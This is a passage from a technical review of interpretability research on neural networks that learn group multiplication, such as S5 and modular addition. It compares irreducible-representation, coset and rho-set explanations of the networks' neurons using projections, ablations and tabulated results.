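For larger groups, a single frequency leaves almost no margin. In addition mod 113 with frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores 2 and its neighbours score 1.997. With the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found, weighted equally, the correct answer scores 10 and the best wrong answer, 16 places away, scores 5.2. A handful of frequencies is usually enough. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the number of random frequencies needed for a given margin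 that grows only logarithmically with $n$. For $n = 113$, the bound implies that four random frequencies have at least an even chance of putting the correct answer ahead of every other answer by more than a tenth of its score.

An irrep that is not faithful can also help. In $S_5$, the action on vectors of five coordinates that sum to zero is a four-dimensional irrep called the standard irrep. Its character is the number of objects a permutation leaves in place, minus 1. The correct answer scores 4, and a candidate that differs from it by one swap scores 2. The sign irrep alone gives the correct answer and 59 of the 119 wrong candidates the same score. Adding it to the standard irrep with equal weight raises the correct answer's score to 5 and lowers the score of candidates one swap away to 1. The highest-scoring wrong candidates then differ from the correct answer by a three-cycle and score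 2, so the margin grows from 2 to 3.

### Projecting the weights and activations

Chughtai and colleagues find out which irreps a network uses by examining it layer by layer. Their main example is one of their $S_5$ networks.

They start with the left embedding, projecting all 128 functions $l_i$ onto the block of an irrep. The irrep's share is the sum of squares after the projection divided by the sum before it. In practice, they write the irrep's $d^2$ matrix entries as columns of 120 numbers, orthonormalise these columns and take dot products with the weights, which gives the same share. They do the same for the right embedding and the unembedding.

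| Irrep of $S_5$ | Chance | Left embedding | Right embedding | Unembedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 84.5% |
| Sign | 0.8% | 6.95% | 6.95% | 9.58% |
| All others | 85.8% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 5.96% |

The sign irrep's share is more than eight times the chance level, though it is small compared with the standard irrep's. The embeddings have rank 17 out of a possible 120, with 16 dimensions for the standard irrep and one for the sign irrep.

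The next step is to project the neurons' outputs. After the ReLU, a neuron's output depends on both inputs, so it is a list of 14,400 numbers, one for each pair of inputs. ReLU outputs are never negative, so they usually have a large positive mean, which would show up as a contribution from the trivial irrep. Chughtai and colleagues subtract this mean first, then measure how much of the remaining variance lies in the span of the entries of $\rho(a)$, of $\rho(b)$ and of $\rho(ab)$. The neurons fall into separate groups, with 119 carrying the standard irrep, seven carrying the sign and two never active. A theorem by He and colleagues now predicts this kind of specialisation for networks that square their sums and train on the whole multiplication table. In such a network, each neuron almost surely converges to a single irrep, together with its complex conjugate.

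GCR predicts the exact form of the logits, which allows a more demanding test than projection onto a block. There are 120 logits for each of the 14,400 input pairs. Adding a constant to all the logits for one pair doesn't affect the network's probabilities, so Chughtai and colleagues subtract the mean for each pair. They then compute the cosine similarity between the full list of 1.7 million logits and the list of values $\chi(abc^{-1})$ for each irrep. The similarity is 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for the sign irrep and zero for the rest. Lists from different irreps are orthogonal, so the squared similarities add up, and the two characters together explain 84.8 per cent of the variance of the logits.

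They call an irrep key if this similarity exceeds 0.005. This threshold is low, since an irrep just above it explains only 0.0025 per cent of the variance. A list of key irreps is therefore best read alongside the share of variance each one explains.

### Removing the key irreps and keeping only them

To check whether the network needs the key irreps, Chughtai and colleagues deleted parts of the neurons' outputs. The intact network has a loss of $2.38 \times 10^{-6}$. Deleting the part that depends on the product through the standard irrep, $\rho_{\text{standard}}(ab)$, raises the loss to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 a network would get by giving all 120 answers equal probability. Deleting the corresponding part for the sign irrep raises the loss to only 0.0009. This fits the scores above, since the sign irrep widens the margin but does not determine the answer alone. Deleting the parts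 that depend on $\rho(a)$ or $\rho(b)$ separately makes no difference.

The opposite test keeps the key irreps and deletes everything else. Replacing the logits with the best combination of the two characters reduced the loss by 70 per cent. Keeping only the 17 directions of the unembedding that belong to the key irreps reduced the loss by 12 per cent. Keeping only the other directions gave a loss of 4.80, which is no better than guessing. The 15 per cent of the logit variance that the characters don't explain is therefore not a second source of correct answers.

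Researchers can also run both tests on snapshots taken during training. Nanda and colleagues call the loss with only the key frequencies the restricted loss, and the loss without them the excluded loss. They measure the excluded loss on the training examples, where a network can also succeed by memorising. In their transformer, the excluded loss began to rise after about 1,400 passes through the training data because the network was relying less on memorised answers and more on the key frequencies. The network's loss on unseen sums began to drop suddenly only after about 9,400 passes. The algorithm formed gradually, well before the jump in performance that makes grokking look abrupt.

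Chughtai and colleagues found the same order of events in $S_5$, where the sign irrep appeared after about 250 passes and the standard irrep after about 50,000. Neither measure can be used to forecast grokking, because computing either one requires knowing the key irreps of the finished network.

### Choosing the group before projecting

The procedure also depends on using the right group. The nonzero remainders mod 113 form a cyclic group of 112 elements under multiplication, but this is hard to see when they are listed in the usual order from 1 to 112. Writing each number as a power of a generator makes the cyclic structure visible. For example, the powers of 2 mod 5 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 have exponents 0, 1, 3 and 2. Multiplying 3 by 4 then corresponds to adding their exponents mod 4, which gives $3 + 2 \equiv 1$. The product is therefore $2^1 = 2$, which matches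 the remainder of 12 mod 5.

Earlier researchers had applied the ordinary Fourier transform to networks that multiply and reported that these networks use every frequency. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained a transformer of the same design as Nanda and colleagues' on multiplication mod 113 and reordered the numbers by their exponents as powers of 3 before taking the transform. In the usual order, there were no key frequencies, and none of the 512 neurons had more than 85 per cent of its variation at a single frequency. After the reordering, the same weights showed four key frequencies, and 496 neurons passed the 85 per cent threshold. A spread over all irreps may therefore mean only that the researcher has projected onto the irreps of the wrong group.

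### Other groups and other random seeds

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups: $S_5$, the cyclic groups $C_{113}$ and $C_{118}$, the symmetry groups $D_{59}$ and $D_{61}$ of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the group $S_6$ of permutations of six objects, and the group $A_5$ of even permutations of five objects. For each group, they trained four networks of the simple design and four transformers, 56 networks in all. The table gives their results for the simple design, with losses averaged over the four networks. "Product terms" are the parts of the neurons' outputs that depend on $\rho(ab)$ for a key irrep.

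| Group | Left embedding in key irreps | Logit variance explained | Loss on unseen pairs | Loss on training pairs without product terms | Loss with only product terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_{113}$ | 99.5% | 93–98% | 0.000016 | 5.95 | 0.0069 |
| $C_{118}$ | 99.8% | 97–98% | 0.000005 | 8.72 | 0.0036 |
| $D_{59}$ | 99.7% | 49–57% | 0.000006 | 12.4 | 0.000002 |
| $D_{61}$ | 99.3% | 50–55% | 0.000018 | 12.0 | 0.000002 |
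| $S_5$ | 100.0% | 39–85% | 0.000010 | 11.7 | 0.0000002 |
| $S_6$ | 99.7% | 35–64% | 0.000050 | 12.2 | 0.000003 |
| $A_5$ | 99.0% | 44–51% | 0.000019 | 9.8 | 0.0000005 |

Removing the product terms makes all 56 networks do worse than guessing. Keeping only these terms lowers the average loss for the five non-abelian groups but raises it several hundredfold for the cyclic groups. In one transformer trained on $C_{118}$, the loss rises from almost zero to 1.01. Some of the networks trained on cyclic groups therefore also rely on something outside the product terms.

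A high embedding share is less informative when the key irreps span most of the dimensions, because random weights would also have a high share. In one of the networks trained on $A_5$, all four nontrivial irreps are key, and together they span 59 of the 60 dimensions. Random weights would therefore have a share of 98.3 per cent, and the trained embedding has 99.1 per cent. The share is much further above chance in the main $S_5$ network, where random weights would have a share of 14 per cent in the two key irreps.

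The characters explain 84.8 per cent of the logit variance in the main $S_5$ network, the highest figure for any of the 40 networks trained on non-abelian groups. In many of the others, they explain only about half. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the rest to by-products of the ReLUs, which can only approximate a matrix product. The ablations support this explanation to the extent that the correct answers do not depend on the unexplained variance. But the characters do not yet give a complete description of what the networks compute when half the output variance remains unexplained.

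The choice of irreps varies from one random seed to the next, even when the group, the training method and the architecture stay the same. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks of the simple design on $S_5$. Most often a network ended up with two key irreps, typically the sign and the standard irrep, but some had more. The product of the standard irrep with the sign, which is also four-dimensional, and the two five-dimensional irreps appeared less often. The six-dimensional irrep never appeared. Dimension alone can't account for this, since the two four-dimensional irreps differ in frequency. (Wu and colleagues later traced the difference to the number of neurons that each irrep needs.)

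The number of key irreps also depends on the architecture, so researchers have to check whether each network uses only a few. On $C_{113}$, the simple networks had between 10 and 15 key frequencies, and the transformers had only three or four. McCracken and colleagues report that networks trained to add mod $n$ learn all of the about $n/2$ frequencies when they have a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding. Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number sharply.

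Chughtai and colleagues use these results to separate two versions of the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks arrive at similar internal solutions. Under strong universality, networks trained in similar ways would learn the same features and circuits, which here means the same irreps. The results from the 50 seeds are evidence against this. Under weak universality, networks share general principles but implement them with somewhat arbitrarily chosen parts. Chughtai and colleagues take GCR to be the shared principle and the irreps to be the parts, so the strength of their argument for weak universality depends on how strong the evidence is that the networks multiply matrices.

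### How the neurons multiply

Steps 1 and 3 of GCR are easy for a network. The embeddings can store $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ as tables, and the unembedding can store $\rho(c^{-1})$, because the trace in step 3 is a fixed linear combination of the entries of $\rho(ab)$. Step 2 is harder because the network must multiply two quantities that both change with the input, using only a single layer of ReLUs.

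For the sign irrep, Chughtai and colleagues could read the multiplication directly from the weights. Write $s(a)$ for the sign of $a$. Four types of neuron are enough:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s(a)+s(b)) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s(a)-s(b)) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s(a)-s(b)) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-s(a)+s(b)) = 2\,s(ab).$$

If the signs agree, one of the first two terms is 2 and the others are 0. If they differ, one of the last two is 2, and the total is −2. The main network has seven sign neurons, two each of three of these types and one of the fourth.

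The same calculation accounts for the variance of the sign neurons. Checking the four combinations of signs confirms that

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s(a)-s(b)) = \tfrac12\big(1 + s(a) - s(b) - s(ab)\big).$$

Once we subtract the mean, the terms in $s(a)$, $s(b)$ and $s(ab)$ are equally large, so each should explain a third of the variance. In the measurements, each explains 33.3 per cent.

For the standard irrep, GCR does not predict or explain how much of the variance comes from the product term, $\rho(ab)$. In the 119 standard neurons, the entries of $\rho(a)$ explain 39.6 per cent of the variance, those of $\rho(b)$ 37.1 per cent and those of $\rho(ab)$ only 11.3 per cent, with 12.1 per cent left over. The 16 entries of $\rho(ab)$ span only 16 of 14,400 dimensions, so their share is still about a hundred times the chance level. The ablations also showed that the product term is the only one the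 network needs.

Chughtai and colleagues also reconstructed the matrices $\rho(ab)$ from the neurons' outputs with a mean squared error below $10^{-8}$. This is weaker evidence of matrix multiplication than the small error suggests, because they first project the outputs onto the span of the entries of $\rho(ab)$. An accurate reconstruction therefore mainly confirms that the neurons together cover all 16 entries.

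They do sketch how ReLUs might multiply the matrices. If two numbers $x$ and $y$ are each −1, 0 or 1, then

$$xy = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-y-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x+y-1).$$

The trained network cannot be doing exactly this. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices entry by entry takes 64 such products, which would require 256 neurons at four per product, but the network has only 119 standard neurons. The formula also subtracts 1 inside each ReLU, and this network's hidden layer has no constant terms. The authors expect the network to use a more efficient scheme but do not identify one. Wu and colleagues confirmed in their own networks that each neuron uses only one irrep, but they object that this explanation treats the ReLU computations "as a black box".

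The logits cannot establish that a network multiplies matrices either, because other algorithms produce the same logits. The standard character of $abc^{-1}$ is the number of objects that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, minus 1, so a network could compute it by counting these objects, without multiplying matrices. Stander and colleagues searched networks of the same design for matrix multiplication and found it only for the sign irrep.

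## When cosets of subgroups explain the same neurons

Stander and colleagues propose that the neurons test whether the product lies in particular cosets, rather than multiplying matrices, and that the output layer combines the results. For example, the permutations that send object 1 to object 5 form a coset. There are 25 such cosets, one for each pair of starting object and destination.

### Neurons that test for a coset

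The sign neurons fit this description. The even permutations form a normal subgroup, $A_5$, and its only other coset is the odd permutations, so the cosets of $a$ and $b$ determine the coset of $ab$. Stander and colleagues found at least two sign neurons in every network they trained. Both accounts explain these neurons in the same way, since multiplying the one-dimensional matrices of the sign representation means multiplying signs.

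The sign only halves the number of candidates, and the only other normal subgroups of $S_5$ are the trivial one and the whole group. For a subgroup that is not normal, the left cosets of $a$ and $b$ usually do not determine the left coset of $ab$. For example, knowing where $a$ and $b$ each send object 5 is usually not enough to work out where $ab$ sends it. The network can instead use where $b$ sends object 1 and which object $a$ sends to 5. If $b$ sends 1 to $k$ and $a$ sends $k$ to 5, then $ab$ sends 1 to 5.

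Stander and colleagues describe a neuron that checks for this match with the following numbers.

| Object $k$ | Left input, if $a$ sends $k$ to 5 | Right input, if $b$ sends 1 to $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

(Their example has the left permutation act first, so $a$ and $b$ swap roles there.) Suppose $a$ sends 4 to 5. The left input is then 2, and the sum is zero only if the right input is −2, which means $b$ sends 1 to 4. In general, the two numbers cancel exactly when the product sends 1 to 5.

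The left input depends on the right coset of the subgroup that fixes 5, and the right input on the left coset of the subgroup that fixes 1. These subgroups are conjugate, and the permutations that send 1 to 5 form a coset of both. The same construction works for any subgroup $H$ and a conjugate $K = gHg^{-1}$, which share the coset $Hg^{-1} = g^{-1}K$. For each right coset of $H$ that could contain $a$, $ab$ is in the shared coset exactly when $b$ is in one particular left coset of $K$. This pairs the right cosets of $H$ with the left cosets of $K$, and a neuron can assign opposite numbers to the two cosets in each pair.

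The ReLU loses some of this information. Of the 25 combinations of table rows, five give zero, ten a positive sum and ten a negative one. The neuron is therefore silent in 15 combinations, and in only a third of these does the product send 1 to 5. If it fires, the product certainly does not. A second neuron with all its inputs negated fires in the ten combinations that the first neuron misses. Since

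$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|,$$

the two together are silent only when the product sends 1 to 5.

The output layer can then lower the logits of all candidates that send 1 to 5 whenever either neuron fires. With such a pair for each of the 25 cosets, which takes 50 of the 128 neurons, the correct answer's logit is never lowered. A wrong candidate sends at least one object somewhere that $ab$ does not, so the pair for that coset fires and lowers the candidate's logit. Stander and colleagues report that the unembedding weights do almost exactly this.

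If every pair that fires lowered the logits by the same amount, the logit of $c$ would be the standard character of $abc^{-1}$ minus 4. The network would then assign the same probabilities as one that ran GCR with the standard irrep.

### Measuring concentration on cosets

Stander and colleagues noticed the pattern in a histogram of one neuron's inputs, which took only a few distinct values. The values were nearly constant on the cosets of a 20-element subgroup, $F_{20}$, made up of the maps $x \mapsto \alpha x + \beta$ mod 5 with $\alpha \neq 0$. To look for the same pattern elsewhere, they defined the concentration of a function $f$ on the cosets of $H$ as

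$$C_H(f) = \frac{\sum_{gH} \mathrm{Var}\big[f|_{gH}\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[f]}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the variances of $f$ within each coset. A function that is constant on every coset scores 0, so low values mean high concentration. If there are $k$ cosets, the differences between them account for a share $1 - C_H(f)/k$ of the variance of $f$. After 100,000 training steps, the neuron in the histogram scored 2.96 on the six cosets of $F_{20}$, which explained about half of its variance. By 130,000 steps, its score was below $10^{-5}$.

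$S_5$ has only 156 subgroups, so a computer can find the one with the lowest score for each neuron. The search has to leave out the trivial subgroup, whose one-element cosets give every function a score of 0. The whole group always scores exactly 1 because it has a single coset, so a minimum below 1 means that some smaller subgroup does better. This is a demanding threshold. For a subgroup that fixes one object, which has five cosets, a score below 1 means that the cosets explain more than 80 per cent of the variance. Random weights would score about 4.8 for that subgroup.

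Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$. More than 99.2 per cent of the neurons scored below 1, and most of those scored below $10^{-6}$. Every network had at least a few neurons for subgroups that fix one object, and many also used other subgroups. GCR does not predict this, because a matrix product does not require its inputs to be constant on cosets.

### Removing neurons and changing the circuit

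When Stander and colleagues removed all neurons with a score of 1 or more, accuracy did not change in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks and fell to 99 and 98 per cent in the other two. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test removes only about one neuron per network. A stricter cutoff of $10^{-5}$ removes 24 of the 128 neurons in the median network, and at least three quarters of the networks still get every product right. At $10^{-7}$ many networks fail, but the median network keeps its perfect accuracy after losing 42 neurons.

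These tests show that the networks rely mostly on neurons that are constant on cosets. To find out how the networks use these neurons, Stander and colleagues made changes to the circuit for which their account gives specific predictions. The table gives averages over the 128 networks.

| Change | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | $1.97 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Exchange the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 |
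| Negate both inputs to every neuron | 100% | $1.97 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Negate only the left input | 0% | 22.39 |
| Negate only the right input | 0% | 22.36 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | $3.69 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Add noise with mean −1 and variance 1 | 98% | 0.0021 |
| Add noise with mean 1 and variance 1 | 88% | 0.029 |

Exchanging the embeddings gives each neuron information about the wrong kind of coset, and the network does no better than guessing. Negating one input makes it do much worse than guessing. In the example neuron, the numbers then cancel when $a$ sends 2 to 5 and $b$ sends 1 to 4, so the neuron stays inactive for products that do not send 1 to 5 and can fire for those that do. Negating both inputs preserves every cancellation. Noise with a positive mean does more damage than noise with a negative mean because it makes neurons fire when they should be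 inactive.

The most striking result is that loss drops when the absolute value replaces ReLU, even though the networks weren't trained with it. This fits the coset circuit well, because a neuron with an absolute value outputs zero only when its two inputs cancel, so it no longer needs a partner with negated inputs. Stander and colleagues describe the drop as a strange property that GCR does not predict. However, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = x/2 + |x|/2$, and the linear term cannot help to combine $a$ with $b$, so removing it could help other circuits too. Wu and colleagues later questioned how much these interventions establish.

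### Why a coset function looks like an irrep

The indicator $f$ of the subgroup $H = \{123, 213\}$ of $S_3$ is the function that is 1 on $H$ and 0 elsewhere. With the elements in the order 123, 231, 312, 132, 213, 321, $f$ is the vector $(1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0)$, and the squares of its entries sum to 2.

The trivial part of $f$ is its mean, 1/3 everywhere. Its squares sum to 2/3, which is a third of the total. The sign part is zero, because $H$ contains one even and one odd permutation. What remains is

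$$\left( \tfrac23, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13 \right),$$

which lies in the block of the two-dimensional irrep. Its squares sum to 4/3. The shares are therefore 1/3 trivial, 0 sign and 2/3 two-dimensional, and after we subtract the mean, the function lies entirely in one irrep.

The same would happen with any three values on the three left cosets of $H$. Left multiplication permutes these cosets just as $S_3$ permutes three objects, so the functions that are constant on each coset form a copy of the representation on vectors $(x, y, z)$, which splits into the trivial irrep and the two-dimensional one.

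In $S_5$, the functions that are constant on the five left cosets of the subgroup fixing object 1 split into the trivial irrep and the standard irrep. The right input of the example neuron takes the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 on these cosets. These values average to zero, so the input lies entirely in the standard irrep. The same holds for the left input, with right cosets in place of left ones. Projecting this neuron onto the irreps would show perfect concentration, as Chughtai and colleagues saw for their standard neurons, although the neuron only compares two positions in a list of five.

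Concentration in an irrep therefore narrows down the functions a neuron can use but does not identify the mechanism, because both a matrix product and a coset test can use functions from the same block. In the block of the standard irrep, the functions that are constant on the left cosets of one particular point-fixing subgroup fill only four of the 16 dimensions. Finding that a neuron is constant on those cosets thus adds information that a projection onto the whole block cannot reveal.

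### Where the two accounts differ

$S_5$ has 156 subgroups but only seven irreps, so subgroups and irreps don't correspond one to one. If they did, the two accounts might describe a single algorithm. The gap widens quickly for larger groups, and $S_{12}$ has more than ten billion subgroups but only 77 irreps. These counts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because conjugate subgroups involve the same irreps, but the subgroups of $S_5$ still form 19 conjugacy classes, more than its seven irreps.

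Most subgroups also involve several irreps. For an irrep of dimension $d$, let $m$ be the dimension of the space of vectors that every element of $H$ leaves unchanged. The irrep's share in the indicator of $H$ is $dm|H|/|G|$. In $S_3$, the swap 213 leaves one line of the plane unchanged, so the share is $2 \times 1 \times 2/6 = 2/3$, as above. The table gives the shares for some subgroups of $S_5$, after subtracting the mean. "Five" is the five-dimensional irrep that appears when $S_5$ permutes pairs of objects, and "× sign" means the product with the sign irrep.

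| Subgroup of $S_5$ | Size | Standard | Standard × sign | Five | Five × sign | Six | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even permutations, $A_5$ | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Fixing one object | 24 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $F_{20}$ | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping a pair of objects together | 12 | 44.4% | 0 | 55.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even and fixing one object | 12 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.1% |
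| Symmetries of a pentagon, $D_{10}$ | 10 | 0 | 0 | 45.5% | 45.5% | 0 | 9.1% |
| Identity and one swap | 2 | 20.3% | 6.8% | 25.4% | 16.9% | 30.5% | 0 |

Apart from the trivial subgroup and the whole group, only the subgroups of the first three kinds in the table lie in a single irrep.

Each trained neuron nevertheless concentrates in one irrep, even when its subgroup involves several. This can happen because a neuron can take a different value on every coset, and suitable values cancel all the irreps but one. Stander and colleagues found neurons for the subgroup $D_{10}$ in either of the five-dimensional irreps, depending on the training run. They argue that GCR would treat these as different circuits although they behave identically.

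"Identically" is too strong. A function in the "five × sign" block that is constant on the left cosets of $D_{10}$ is also constant on the larger left cosets of an $F_{20}$ that contains it. In the "five" block, such a function takes opposite values on the two halves of each larger coset. So the irrep affects which permutations a neuron's output can distinguish. The coset account doesn't explain why each neuron settles on one irrep, as Stander and colleagues acknowledge, and GCR doesn't explain why neurons are constant on cosets.

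They offer the unembedding weights as further evidence. These weights have an average correlation of 0.81 between neurons that test for the same coset, and about zero between neurons for different conjugates of one subgroup. This shows that the output layer groups neurons by coset, but it isn't evidence against irreps, because the block of an irrep contains many mutually orthogonal functions.

They did not find matrix multiplication, but some other networks that learn groups do use it. Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025), in *Learning Words in Groups*, studied networks whose hidden units multiply a number from $a$ by a number from $b$, with no ReLU. Within an irrep, these networks often learned to multiply matrices with the smallest possible number of such products. The best-known method of this kind is Strassen's, which multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices with seven products instead of the usual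 eight. This solution is much easier to reach with units that multiply their inputs than with ReLUs, so the result does not settle what happens in the $S_5$ networks.

Cosets also can't explain the neurons in networks that learn addition mod 113, since 113 is prime and the group has no subgroups other than itself and the trivial one. To cover such cases, McCracken and colleagues use a looser notion, the approximate coset.

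### Later tests

*Irreducible representations versus cosets* (2026) compares two groups of order 104 with the same character table. The dihedral group is the symmetry group of a regular polygon with 52 sides, and the dicyclic group belongs to the same family as $Q_8$. The dihedral group has 53 subgroups of order 2, while the dicyclic group has only one. Each group has 25 two-dimensional irreps. All of the dihedral group's are of real type, but 13 of the dicyclic group's are of quaternionic type. Measurements based only on the character table cannot distinguish the groups, so any difference between networks trained on the two groups must come from structure that the table does not capture.

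The author trained one-layer transformers on both groups and used linear probes, which are linear classifiers that try to read a property from a network's internal activations. The probes often identified, with perfect accuracy, which coset of a normal subgroup contained the product. But the irreps in which the network concentrated gave the same information at least as well. For both groups, the probes were on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than predictions based on those irreps.

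The author concludes that cosets add nothing to the irreps. That is true of the information the probes can detect, but it is not evidence against coset circuits. Functions that are constant on cosets are made of irreps, so a network that ran a coset circuit could give the same result. The probes also covered only normal subgroups, whereas Stander and colleagues' main circuit relies on subgroups that are not normal. Both the probes and the comparison are correlational, so they do not show what the network uses to compute its answer.

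The author also measured how much of the variance in the logits the full matrices of $abc^{-1}$ explain beyond what its character explains. With 27 pairs of networks, the averages were 7.4 per cent for the dihedral group and 5.5 per cent for the dicyclic group. The author called the lack of a significant difference "a real null", but later found a significant difference with 105 pairs, 6.3 against 3.8 per cent, in the opposite direction to the one expected. The clearest contrast was in training, though neither account predicts how long training takes. Of 38 networks for each group, 35 learned the dihedral group, after about 20,000 passes through the data on average, and 29 learned the dicyclic group, after about 40,000.

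Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, asked more broadly which group theory concepts one can recover from trained networks. Probes trained to tell whether both inputs belonged to a given subgroup usually did substantially better than probes for random subsets of the same size. The researchers found no similar sign that the networks had learned the identity element. When they kept an element $g$ out of the training data, no network could reliably predict that $ge = g$.

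The results for subgroups varied between runs, even among accurate networks. Transformers that took more than 100 passes through the data to learn $S_5$ showed a detectable trace of $A_5$, while those that learned it within 20 to 50 passes did not. This suggests that networks can learn the group in different ways. It doesn't help distinguish cosets from irreps as the explanation, because a permutation belongs to $A_5$ exactly when the sign irrep maps it to $+1$.

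Two studies report coset structure in other groups. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* finds neurons that respond to exact or approximate cosets in dihedral groups. In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues (2026) studied groups such as pairs of remainders mod $p$, where each coordinate is added separately, and found that the neurons respond only to cosets.

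In these groups of pairs, however, concentration in an irrep already implies coset structure. For example, the function $\cos(2\pi(x+y)/p)$ depends only on $x + y$, so it is constant on the cosets of the subgroup where $x + y = 0$. The two descriptions differ only in groups like $S_5$, where an irrep's block contains many functions that are not constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup. In those groups, evidence for coset structure has to come from the particular functions that the neurons use inside the block. Wu and colleagues examined these functions and found sets of vectors that the irrep only permutes, which let them connect the two accounts.

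## Reading the weights inside one irreducible part

A function in the block of the standard irrep of $S_5$ has 16 coefficients. Wu and colleagues fitted these coefficients for every neuron in their networks and found that each neuron compares two vectors from a small set. In about half of their $S_5$ networks, the neurons together cover all the pairs in that set. Unlike GCR, this explains what the ReLUs do. It also explains why the same neurons look like irreps to one team and cosets to another.

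### Vectors that an irrep only permutes

In the standard irrep, $S_5$ acts on vectors of five coordinates that sum to zero. Let $w_k$ be the vector with 4/5 in position $k$ and −1/5 in the other four. If a permutation $g$ sends object $k$ to object $m$, then $\rho(g)w_k = w_m$, so the irrep permutes these five vectors exactly as the group permutes the five objects. Each vector has squared length 4/5 and any two have dot product −1/5, so they are evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions.

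Wu and colleagues define a rho-set as a finite set of vectors that an irrep $\rho$ permutes among themselves. The three corners of the triangle are a rho-set for the two-dimensional irrep of $S_3$. They extracted rho-sets in three dimensions from networks trained on $S_4$ and $A_5$, and these form the corners of a tetrahedron and an icosahedron, respectively.

Every irrep has rho-sets, because the images of any vector under the whole group form one. For most vectors in the standard irrep of $S_5$, this set has 120 members. The vector $w_5$ has only five images because the 24 permutations that fix object 5 leave it unchanged. These permutations form the stabiliser of $w_5$. Two permutations in the same left coset of the stabiliser send $w_5$ to the same vector, so any function of $g$ that depends only on $\rho(g)w_5$ is constant on each left coset.

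### The three functions of one neuron

Any function in the block of a $d$-dimensional irrep can be written as $\mathrm{tr}(\rho(g)A)$, where $A$ is a $d \times d$ matrix of coefficients. Wu and colleagues found three such matrices for each neuron by least squares, one for each of its functions $l$, $r$ and $u$. All three were close to rank one, meaning that a column vector times a row vector reproduces the matrix. (For networks that square their sums, He and colleagues derive this form from the training dynamics.) Several of the vectors also coincided. Up to scaling, the three functions are

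$$l(a) = p^\top \rho(a)\, v, \qquad r(b) = -v^\top \rho(b)\, q, \qquad u(c) = -p^\top \rho(c)\, q.$$

The vectors $p$ and $q$ come from a rho-set and vary between neurons, while $v$ is the same for all neurons that use the irrep. To find the rho-set, the team clustered the fitted vectors and checked that $\rho(g)$ maps each cluster centre close to another for every $g$ in the group.

For the neuron with $p = w_5$ and $q = w_1$, the left input is $v_k$ if $a$ sends object $k$ to 5, and the right input is $-v_m$ if $b$ sends 1 to $m$, where $v_1, \dots, v_5$ are the coordinates of $v$. With $v = (-4, -2, 0, 2, 4)$, these are the inputs of the neuron that Stander and colleagues used to illustrate the coset circuit. The two inputs cancel when the product sends 1 to 5. The third function, which is new, is −4/5 if the candidate $c$ sends 1 to 5 and 1/5 if it does not, so when the neuron fires it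 lowers the logits of candidates that send 1 to 5 and slightly raises the rest.

### Adding up all the pairs

A complete circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair $(p, q)$ from the rho-set $\mathcal{B}$, or several neurons whose combined weight is the same for each pair. Together they contribute

$$f(c \mid a, b) = -\sum_{p,\,q \in \mathcal{B}} p^\top \rho(c)\, q \;\, \mathrm{ReLU}\big(p^\top \rho(a)\, v - v^\top \rho(b)\, q\big)$$

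to the logit of $c$. The inputs $a$ and $b$ appear inside the ReLU, and $c$ appears outside it. A change of variables brings all three together.

Let $\tilde p = \rho(a^{-1})\,p$ and $\tilde q = \rho(b)\,q$. The matrices of $\rho$ preserve lengths, so the transpose of $\rho(a)$ is $\rho(a^{-1})$. The expression inside the ReLU becomes $v^\top(\tilde p - \tilde q)$, and the factor outside it becomes $\tilde p^\top \rho(a^{-1}cb^{-1})\,\tilde q$. Since $\rho$ only permutes the rho-set, $\tilde p$ and $\tilde q$ also run through all its pairs, and the sum is

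$$f(c \mid a, b) = -\sum_{\tilde p,\,\tilde q \in \mathcal{B}} \tilde p^\top \rho(a^{-1}cb^{-1})\, \tilde q \;\, \mathrm{ReLU}\big(v^\top(\tilde p - \tilde q)\big).$$

The logit now depends on $a$, $b$ and $c$ only through the element $h = a^{-1}cb^{-1}$, which is the identity exactly when $c = ab$. Wu and colleagues call such a function bi-equivariant. Multiplying $a$ on the left by $g$ has the same effect on the logits as multiplying every candidate $c$ on the left by $g^{-1}$, and the same holds for $b$ with multiplication on the right. The trained networks approximately satisfy this symmetry, although their architecture does not require it.

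It remains to show that the logit is highest when $h$ is the identity. For the standard irrep, $\tilde p^\top \rho(h)\,\tilde q$ is 4/5 if $h$ takes $\tilde q$ to $\tilde p$ and −1/5 otherwise. Substituting these values gives

$$f = \frac15 \sum_{j,k} \mathrm{ReLU}(v_j - v_k) \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{5} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{h(k)} - v_k\big).$$

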